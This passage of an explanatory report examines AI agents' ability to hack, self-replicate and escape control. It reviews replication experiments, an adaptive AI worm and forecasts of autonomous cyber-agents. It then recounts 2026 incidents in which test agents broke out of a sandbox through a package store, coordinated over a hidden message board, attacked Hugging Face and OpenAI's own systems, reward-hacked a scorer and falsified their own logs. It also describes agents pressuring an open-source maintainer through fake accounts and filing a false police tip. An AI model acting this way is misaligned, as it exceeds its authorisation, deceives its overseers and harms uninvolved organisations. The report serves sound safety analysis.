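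The best-known result came from a separate demonstration with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to the agent on the first. It broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself there and passed on the instruction. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it after the fourth machine.

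This was a real chain, run over the internet with no saved states, but one successful run does not give a success rate. At 33 per cent per step, three steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts. The researchers had also chosen machines with suitable processors, given each one a flaw, and set up every machine so that the same name in the instruction led to the next target. The agents therefore had to work out how to break in, but did not have to find targets themselves.

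### A worm on a network of 33 machines

A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Toronto, tested what happens when an agent does have to look around. Ordinary computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws they rely on stops them. The team built a worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine it encounters.

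The worm started with no knowledge of the test network, an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and spread to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. In some runs it reached the seventh generation of copies.

Individual attempts were much less successful. The worm identified the right flaw in 82 per cent of attempts and exploited it in 44 per cent, usually failing because the model had written faulty attack code. It made up for this with repeated attempts. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try a different approach later. The copies also shared the passwords they found, and reserved targets to avoid duplicating work.

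Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a processor able to run the model, but the other 28 were still vulnerable. A copy on a weaker machine sent its questions to a model running elsewhere and carried out the answers. This makes the scarcity of suitable servers less of an obstacle, because an agent needs only some machines that can run the model and can use the rest to extend its reach. However, the copies on weaker machines would stop working if defenders found and shut down every machine running the model.

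To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran the model on a shared pool of processors during the main trials, so only the agent's software, not the model, spread to 62 per cent of the network. They tested the full installation, including the model, separately, and it worked in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. They had also written tools for the routine parts of replication, which Palisade left to the agent, because the model made constant errors without them. With those tools, the worm installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over.

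As in Palisade's test, every machine had at least one flaw and nothing was defending it. Three machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. When given the published descriptions of these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on fixing flaws promptly. The worm also rewrote its own code several times to get past security controls inside the test machines. The researchers had expected that an agent might interfere with any safeguard it could reach, so they had put the real containment outside those machines.

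### Televisions and other cheap devices

In October 2026, several news outlets reported, based on research from Anthropic, that AI models might soon spread across smart televisions and ovens. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that an AI system could spread without the expensive processors used in earlier experiments, and that nobody could shut it down from a central point.

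*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of several experiments, in which researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it. People, not the model, did the dividing, so the experiment tested the hardware. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), gives the speed as 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that rate, a 400-token reply takes about 17 minutes, and an intrusion that needed 50,000 tokens would take about a day and a half.

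In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model had to get a second small model running on nine kinds of hardware, and succeeded on eight. This matters because most of the failures in Palisade's test were in moving and starting a model, and household devices vary far more than rented servers do.

The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. An agent started on one and had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the fifth. But the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters, so here too a stronger model was installing a weaker one. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but could not reliably complete them in sequence. Leaving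 notes for later copies helped the smaller models with the set-up step, where their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that he pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security measures. Kurtzer is right about breaking in. Entering a machine that needs no password is not evidence that an agent can hack, and in this respect the study is closer to Pan and colleagues' than to Palisade's. His objection is weaker when applied to copying,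 because the agents found it hard to set up a model on unfamiliar hardware even when they needed no password to get in.

Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, copies running on hijacked devices would have little computing power. The researchers compared such a system with Kimwolf, an existing network of hijacked devices that included more than two million at its peak. Two million devices, in groups of fifteen, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would equal that of only about 40 H100s, the processors used in data centres. Palisade's largest model needed two H100s. The population of copies would be hard to remove but would do every task slowly.

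### How many targets does a copy need?

A population of copies grows if each one makes more than one new copy on average. The expected number is simple to work out:

- Expected new copies per copy = targets tried × chance of success per try

The population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. At the 6 per cent success rate from the third step of Palisade's chain, each copy needs about 17 reachable targets, since 16 would produce 0.96 new copies and 17 would produce 1.02. At 33 per cent, it needs about four, since three would produce 0.99 and four would produce 1.32.

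Growth is slow just above the threshold. The population takes about 35 generations to double at 1.02 new copies per copy, but only two and a half at 1.32. Chance also matters a good deal at the beginning. If the first copy tries four targets and has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding on each, it has a 20 per cent chance of failing on all four. Its whole line has about a 45 per cent chance of eventually dying out, even though each copy makes 1.32 new copies on average.

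Extending this arithmetic shows why it should not be taken as a forecast. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and it cites ten days as the time a typical organisation takes to detect an intrusion. If a copy spends an hour on each of four targets, a generation lasts four hours, and ten days is 60 generations. The sixtieth would contain about 17 million copies, each on its own data-centre processor. The copies would run out of vulnerable machines long before that.

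The success rates come from machines that the researchers had made vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. Most machines an agent tried on the internet would lack the vulnerabilities, the processors or both. If one machine in ten had the right hardware and one in ten of those were as weak as the test targets (both fractions are invented), the 33 per cent chance would fall to 0.33 per cent, and each copy would need to try about 304 machines instead of four. The agent would also have to find these machines, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* does not test. Using a model running on other machines, as the Toronto worm did, would ease the hardware limit, but the agent would still have to find vulnerable machines.

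Detection affects how many targets a copy can try, because a copy that lasts an hour can try fewer than one that lasts a week. Copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes and then running a processor hard, and a network administrator could notice both. But companies that work with AI do these things every day, so a copy would stand out much less there than at a dentist's office. Searching for hundreds of targets would make a copy even easier to notice, which could leave it less time to try them.

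The Toronto experiment gives some idea of how spread on a real network differs from the formula. If every copy had kept producing more copies at a constant rate, the number of infected machines would have grown faster and faster. Guan and colleagues instead saw it rise in roughly a straight line and then level off as the worm ran out of easy targets, even though every machine on the network had a flaw and nobody was trying to stop the worm.

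## How could a deliberate attack turn into loss of control?

A deliberate attack becomes loss of control if a person or state launches an AI agent to break into computers and then cannot stop it or keep it to its intended targets. Launching the agent is misuse, so a single event would involve both worries about AI hacking. The replication experiments came close to this situation, except that the researchers controlled the machines and could switch them off.

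One of the main doubts about uncontrolled agents is whether an agent that escaped from its developer would have a reason to break into other systems. This doubt doesn't apply to an agent launched as a weapon, because it has already been instructed to break in. It remains uncertain whether such an agent would exceed its instructions and whether its operator could then stop it. Hacking skill is therefore more directly relevant to this kind of loss of control than to an escape.

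### Two attacks that outran their authors

Computer worms were getting out of their creators' control long before AI agents existed. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that infected thousands of computers within 24 hours, about a tenth of all those on the internet. The American appeals court that upheld his conviction found that he had wanted the worm to use little of each computer's capacity. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself anyway. Morris had underestimated how often that would happen, and the copies accumulated until computers stalled. He and a friend then sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

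NotPetya, a worm that destroyed data in 2017, had a much more hostile purpose. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) attributes it to Russia and describes its aim as damaging Ukraine. By the paper's figures, it infected about 670,000 machines, some 500,000 of them in Ukraine. Only about a quarter of the infections were in other countries, but those countries suffered most of the economic damage. Ukraine's finance minister put the country's loss at 0.5 per cent of GDP, or about $560 million. The one academic estimate that Halstead and Righetti found puts the losses of companies outside Ukraine, and of businesses that depended on them, at $9.1 billion, more than 16 times as much.

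Halstead and Righetti consider the minister's figure unreliable, and the academic estimate may overstate the damage by counting sales that victims lost to rivals. But even under Halstead and Righetti's own lower estimate of $2.6 billion worldwide, nearly four-fifths of the damage would have been outside Ukraine. The worm reached the shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and it also harmed companies in Russia.

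An attacker can cause damage beyond the target without losing control. Halstead and Righetti distinguish between the attacker's aim, the side effects the attacker foresaw, and those the attacker didn't foresee. An attacker who foresees wide damage and accepts it is simply reckless. Morris clearly lost control of his worm, because he tried to stop it and failed. NotPetya is harder to classify. Much of the damage may have been accidental, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much Russia expected.

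Morris's worm and NotPetya could use only the methods their creators had written into them. A worm built on an AI agent can look for any bug, as an expert interviewed for Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) points out. An agent that chooses its own targets could also go beyond what its operator intended in a way that neither worm could. If it were told to weaken an enemy's economy, it might decide that a bank in a neutral country was a useful target. The operator could not predict that judgement about the goal by reading the code. But the same flexibility might make an agent easier to confine, because an agent that can recognise a hospital could leave it alone, if its operator had asked for that and the agent complied.

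### A forecast of autonomous attackers

The fullest account of how an operator might lose control of such a weapon is *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, published in March 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It describes agents, called HACCAs, that would plan and run whole hacking campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. Each would be at least as capable as ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. A HACCA would also obtain and manage its own computers and money, so it may be able to keep going after its operator wants it to stop.

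Ee and colleagues suggest 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become feasible. They extrapolate from the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, and take one month of work (about 192 hours) as the target:

| Type of task | Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
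| Hacking | 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |

The report calls this a naive extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. At 80 per cent reliability, the model behind the first row could manage only 55-minute tasks, and the same trend would reach one-month tasks in mid-2030, about 20 months later than at 50 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate may be enough when an attacker can retry without consequences, but against a watchful defender one failed step can expose the whole operation. The tests also leave out abilities a long campaign would need, such as coordination among many agents.

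There are also reasons to expect faster progress. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts in 2025, who typically expected that AI would not give moderately skilled hackers the most powerful kinds of attack code until the early 2030s. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing such code than its predecessors, Halstead and Righetti judged those forecasts conservative.

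### Three ways to lose an attacking agent

The first route in the report is misalignment, in which the agent departs from what its operator wanted. An agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network might spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. The evidence is mostly laboratory experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown, along with mishaps such as a coding agent that deleted a company's code and tried to cover it up. None involved an attack lasting months. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely training alone is to produce serious misalignment.

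The evidence for sabotage is stronger, because researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can manipulate AI models through hidden instructions or corrupted training. An enemy state might take over an agent's command channel and use the agent to attack its owner's infrastructure. The owner would have lost control of the agent, but the attack would still be misuse by the state that took it over. Loss of control and misuse can therefore both apply to the same agent at the same time, depending on whose intentions are considered.

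In the remaining route, several agents each work as designed but together cause unexpected harm, for example by attacking overlapping networks and causing outages across allied countries. The report compares this to the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems drove share prices down faster than people could react. Such an accident would count as loss of control only if the operators couldn't quickly halt their agents.

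Ee and colleagues call sustained loss of control a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very large consequences. They give no probability for it but think it unlikely with the earliest HACCAs. To remain a threat, a rogue agent would have to fund itself, keep pursuing the same goals, and withstand its developer's attempts to regain control. Even a population of such agents might end up as "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that constant policing keeps in check. Ee and colleagues worry more about agents that could keep improving themselves or find a government willing to shelter them, though they describe these scenarios as highly speculative.

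The report's opening scenario is closer to recent events. In it, an American intelligence agency is testing a HACCA in 2029 when the agent finds a flaw in its sandbox and gets out. Four months after the report appeared, OpenAI's models got out of a real test environment in the Hugging Face incident. The fictional agent goes further, because it has access to its own weights and seems to resurface months later, attacking cloud providers.

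### Why a state might build a weapon it cannot recall

Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that fully autonomous military hacking agents could cause a catastrophe well before anyone builds superintelligent AI. A rogue physical weapon, such as an armed drone, eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software has no such limit. Once it has copied itself widely, seizing one machine doesn't end the attack.

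States might have two reasons to build autonomous hacking agents. The first is to coerce another country by credibly threatening its electricity, fuel or water, so the agents would probably be designed to attack essential services. The second is to have a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the state's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. Such a system would appeal particularly to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Because it has to work when nobody can give it orders, it might be impossible to call off after a false alarm. Competition could push states to field such weapons before testing them properly.

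There is better evidence of an incentive to build autonomous cyberweapons than of the weapons themselves. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, a companion article to the HACCA report, notes that the American cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents for network defence and disruption. That shows interest in autonomous tools, but not in ones without a recall mechanism. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent. They argued that existing AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack, but were weakest at the planning needed to link the stages.

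Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that an autonomous agent would be too brittle to work without people. They reply that computers exchange data in well-specified formats, so an agent online has less to misinterpret than a robot on a battlefield. They add that NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, together did more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. This is evidence that a crude program can do enormous harm, but it doesn't show that a complicated agent would keep working for months, because the worms had almost no decisions to get wrong.

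### The same danger counted as misuse

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimate the risk from AI-enabled worms that involve no such agent. In their model, the danger comes from people who use AI to help write the worm. They deliberately exclude worms that can rewrite themselves after release, as an agent would.

Their model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance of being able to launch a data-destroying worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing. It then combines the results and multiplies by the likely damage. They find that the main obstacle is developing an "elite exploit", which is attack code that works on more than ten million machines, gives the attacker a high level of control, and requires no mistake by the victim. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled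 hackers develop one within three months, the expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the evidence is patchy and their survey had about twenty respondents.

A misuse-only model already gives a very large estimate of risk, which supports the view that human attackers alone account for the concern about AI hacking. But the model does include some loss of control, because worms are hard to control and the damage figures for past attacks include harm that the attackers never planned.

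Halstead and Righetti illustrate their method with an attack that has a 20 per cent chance of happening in a year and would do $10 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $2 billion. Suppose that one such attack in ten (an invented figure) escaped its author's control and did $100 billion of damage, which is about what they think worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have done. The expected damage would then be $3.8 billion.

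- Expected damage = 20% × (90% × $10 billion + 10% × $100 billion) = $3.8 billion

In this example, a fairly small chance of an overrun nearly doubles the expected damage, so an official would have good reason to worry about overruns. But the official could still record the whole $3.8 billion as misuse, because a person starts every attack.

### Do attackers want tools they can't steer?

Most serious attackers have good reasons to avoid uncontrollable weapons. A worm can hit the attacker's own country or allies, and it attracts the police. The criminals behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about ten million machines, never used it for a major attack because its unexpected spread had made it "too hot to use". North Korea, which apparently released WannaCry to raise money, collected only about $250,000 in ransoms from it, but has since stolen up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency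 exchange in a targeted attack. Russia is not known to have released another worm since NotPetya. The makers of Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, programmed it to erase itself in 2012, although it had already spread to several other countries.

This record is the best evidence against the argument, and Halstead and Righetti give it a lot of weight. They estimate a 3 per cent chance that at least one leading cyber power would be willing to launch a data-destroying worm in a given year, and a 4 per cent chance for the next tier of states. The experts they surveyed gave median estimates of 35 and 57 per cent, but only four answered.

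This restraint is much weaker among individuals. Between 1998 and 2005 lone hackers regularly released worms, sometimes apparently to show off or cause disruption. Security has since improved, and most lone hackers now lack the skill for such attacks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers and are 99 per cent confident that at least one would launch a destructive worm if able to. If AI supplies that skill, caution among governments and criminal gangs would not prevent an attack. This argument is based on history, unlike the idea that states would accept a "dead hand" they could not recall, which is based on strategic reasoning.

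Attackers who want to keep control can also lose it. WannaCry contained an off switch, a check for a particular web address, whose purpose remains unclear. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher unconnected to the worm registered the address and largely stopped the damage. An enemy could likewise use any off switch it discovered in a state's attacking agent, so the state needs a switch that only its own officers can use, on a system it has built to withstand interference. Just Security notes that agents designed to defeat an enemy's defences are also the most likely to be able to resist shutdown.

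### Can hardware limits or defenders stop it?

A shortage of suitable processors could stop a runaway agent. Ee and colleagues accept that an early one might run out of resources before doing much damage. Dubber and Lazar suggest that a model could be split across many machines, but concede that slow connections between them would limit how quickly it could act. They expected engineers to overcome this within a few years. The later experiment with television boxes showed that splitting a model across cheap devices is possible but so far extremely slow.

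The Toronto worm is the stronger counterexample. Guan and colleagues ran it on a model small enough for a single processor, though researchers in several earlier studies had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of attack. To compensate, they gave the model technical information when it needed it. Their result shows that an attacking agent does not need a frontier model, but because the network was undefended, it does not show that a small model could run a long campaign against a well-defended target.

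The hardware an agent runs on also affects who can end an attack. If it runs on its operator's own machines, the operator can turn it off, however destructive it is. If it uses a commercial model, the company that runs the model can close the account, as Anthropic could when it found spies using Claude in 2025. An attacker who wants to avoid that can use an open-weight model on hacked machines. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm had no central point whose removal would stop it. This protects the attacker from the AI company and the police, but it also removes the simplest way for the attacker to call off the attack.

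Defenders can still disconnect infected machines and repair the flaws, but their speed varies widely, and speed matters more against an agent that can adopt new methods. Ee and colleagues cite an industry study in which organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while attackers began using newly published flaws after five days on average. They also note that large networks of hijacked computers have survived for years despite police action. These observations of ordinary malware support the claim that a widespread agent would be hard to remove completely. Any claim that it would remain dangerous while people hunted it is still a forecast.

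Even a brief overrun can be serious. WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in its first seven hours and did an estimated $1 billion to $4 billion of damage. Ee and colleagues also worry about an agent that reaches systems connected to nuclear command during a crisis. The government under attack might think the intrusion was preparation for a first strike and have to decide how to respond before the agent's operator could explain that it was a mistake.

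## Have AI agents attacked real systems without being told to?

AI agents attacked real organisations several times in 2026 without being told to. The largest case was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's test agents. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reported smaller cases. Most of these agents were doing hacking exercises, so people had told them to attack something, but not these organisations. As far as the published evidence shows, the agents were trying to complete a task or cheat on it, not to escape or survive.

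### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure hacking skill. Each exercise gives an agent software with a particular flaw and tells it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the instructions clearly required agents to use that flaw. An agent that got the flag any other way would fail.

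About 95 per cent of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its public products, and without the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI had a system for scanning models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it on these tests.

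The main remaining safeguard was the sandbox. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory had internet access because it had to download packages.

### Ten weeks of warnings

Agents had begun misusing Artifactory in May, during training and on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't reach. It tried to break into Artifactory to get them but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note in Artifactory asking whether other agents had it.

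| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes through Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory during a hacking test | OpenAI staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI closed the known flaw, rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests |
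| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board, and found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private code | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests |

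OpenAI's repair in early July closed one route to the internet, but in less than two days the agents found another, which relied on a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Rebuilding Artifactory had also erased the agents' messages. The managers handling the outage did not realize that separate agents were communicating, so they treated it as an ordinary security problem.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. Less than 13 hours after their first command, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. They copied four private code repositories, some internal data, and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They also proposed a change to a private repository, but the change never reached the company's working software.

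The agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored files in a stranger's account on a hosting service, using a password that was already public. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion six days before OpenAI began to investigate. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's systems. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face recognised some as ones the intruder had taken. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

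### How 1,200 separate agents worked together

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, nearly all meant to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6 per cent used the board. Many of the others may never have found it, so we can't conclude that they showed restraint. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

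The board let projects outlast the agents working on them. The agent that started it was running low on its computing budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and much more budget left. The second agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents adopted rules for claiming jobs and vetoing risky steps, though they also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait.

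The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their assignment. In the written reasoning that METR examined, they noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the test target. A few refused to take part. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's servers would be unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

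The agents were also inconsistent about what they would refuse to do. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but asked the other agents first. They rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), while hundreds of agents on the same board were breaking into Hugging Face.

The attack ended partly by chance. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

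### What METR could and could not establish

METR's investigation relied on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They estimated that these and the message records covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They didn't take a fee, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits.

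No team could have read that much in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and warned that this may have made those agents' conduct seem better, or their achievements more impressive, than they were.

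OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where noted. The investigators could not run the research model, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The investigators have strong evidence of what the agents did and wrote that week, but the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the causes.

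### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way a task's designers did not intend.

Many of the exercises may have been impossible to solve honestly, which would have left an agent that refused to give up with little to try except cheating. OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

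The agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face to get the answers. Within four hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's short summary of the findings. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags on the first evening.

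METR and OpenAI describe the motive slightly differently. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions. METR concluded that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
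- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or computing infrastructure that could be useful more generally.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

METR did not check these classifications in detail and says the first two motives, both forms of cheating, were often hard to separate.

According to one theory, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek resources. The 66 agents had a narrow goal, and many of them behaved as the theory predicts, pursuing it partly by collecting access that might prove useful later. However, their tasks lasted days at most, and the results are not evidence that the agents would have kept seeking resources after the test ended.

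Some evidence also points against a survival motive. Agents sometimes ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, because the results could help others. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. An agent mainly concerned with keeping itself running would not have agreed to this. The volunteers might still have cared whether the group continued, but the reasoning that METR quotes is about helping other agents pass the test.

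OpenAI traces the behaviour to training that had rewarded similar shortcuts. In one training task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a specified time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the computer it was using, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model had also trained while the earlier message board was in use. If this account is right, the model learned to break out of its limits to finish work, and it learned this partly outside hacking tests.

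The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that they had successfully tested this on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The agents' reasoning showed that the falsification was meant to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt says that it only rarely seemed meant to deceive people, but human investigators depend on the same records.

### Did the weights leave OpenAI?

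Neither OpenAI nor Redwood reports that any model weights left OpenAI or that the agents copied themselves. METR's reconstruction of the attack includes neither step. OpenAI's technical report mentions the weights only when it describes how the company locked them down afterwards.

The agents' commands ran on computers belonging to Hugging Face and to the Modal customer, but the models kept running at OpenAI, so the agents would have stopped if OpenAI had ended the tests. This was a much weaker form of escape than the one Leike warned about.

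On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found tools and secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to regain administrator control and then went further into OpenAI's systems. The new agents could therefore continue the earlier intrusion even though no human or AI had copied a model.

Evidence is scarcest for the days when the agents had the most access inside OpenAI. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, so the only public account of the attack on OpenAI's research cluster is the company's own.

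### Other agents that reached real targets

In the same month, AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with the models' hacking safeguards switched off. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 committed most of the misconduct, while one running GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of unsanctioned actions, according to Scientific American. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted, but Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* quotes AISI as describing "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations".

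To test whether the model attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much less they would attack in ordinary use.

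Like the email scams that METR had considered, this attack relied heavily on deceiving a person, which tests of exploiting software flaws don't measure.

Anthropic had disclosed cases of its own about a week before AISI published its account. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* says that the company reviewed its evaluations and found three occasions when its models had started hacking real organisations. The review covered 141,000 test runs, according to Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, an article from the security company CultureAI. That is a low rate, one known case per 47,000 runs, but a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once could reach 47,000 runs quickly.

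Simonnet adds that neither Anthropic nor Meta, which had a similar incident, noticed at the time. In two of the cases Simonnet covers, someone had left live internet access open, so the agents did not have to break out of a sandbox. These two cases are better evidence of how agents behave when they have an opportunity than of how skilled they are at escaping.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. These happened in both evaluations and internal use, and usually began when Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting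 and reporting the tip unacceptable. Sending a false tip takes no hacking skill, so a model that scored badly on hacking tests could do the same.

In an earlier Anthropic test, described in April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to escape a sandbox and message the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Because the model was following instructions when it escaped, the escape is evidence only of capability, but the posting is some evidence of its propensity to act without instructions.

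The Decoder reports that, before these cases, a METR survey of AI companies had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some sandbox escapes.

### Breaking out is not the same as escaping

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In the July incident, breaking out means leaving the sandbox, and breaking in means entering Hugging Face's systems. A full escape would require a model to run somewhere its developer could not switch it off. Insider infiltration would mean that agents had gained lasting, hidden access to systems inside the company that is supposed to control them.

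OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement and into other systems. They came closer to infiltration than to full escape, since they gained administrator control of a research cluster and left behind material that later agents could use. But OpenAI found this activity and began rebuilding the cluster, and there is no evidence that the agents planned to stay in it.

AISI's agent tried to break in, but didn't have to break out because it already had internet access. Mythos Preview broke out because it had been told to. Anthropic's three cases were at least the beginnings of break-ins. The false police tip fits none of Sourbut's categories, because the agent used a form that anyone could fill in.

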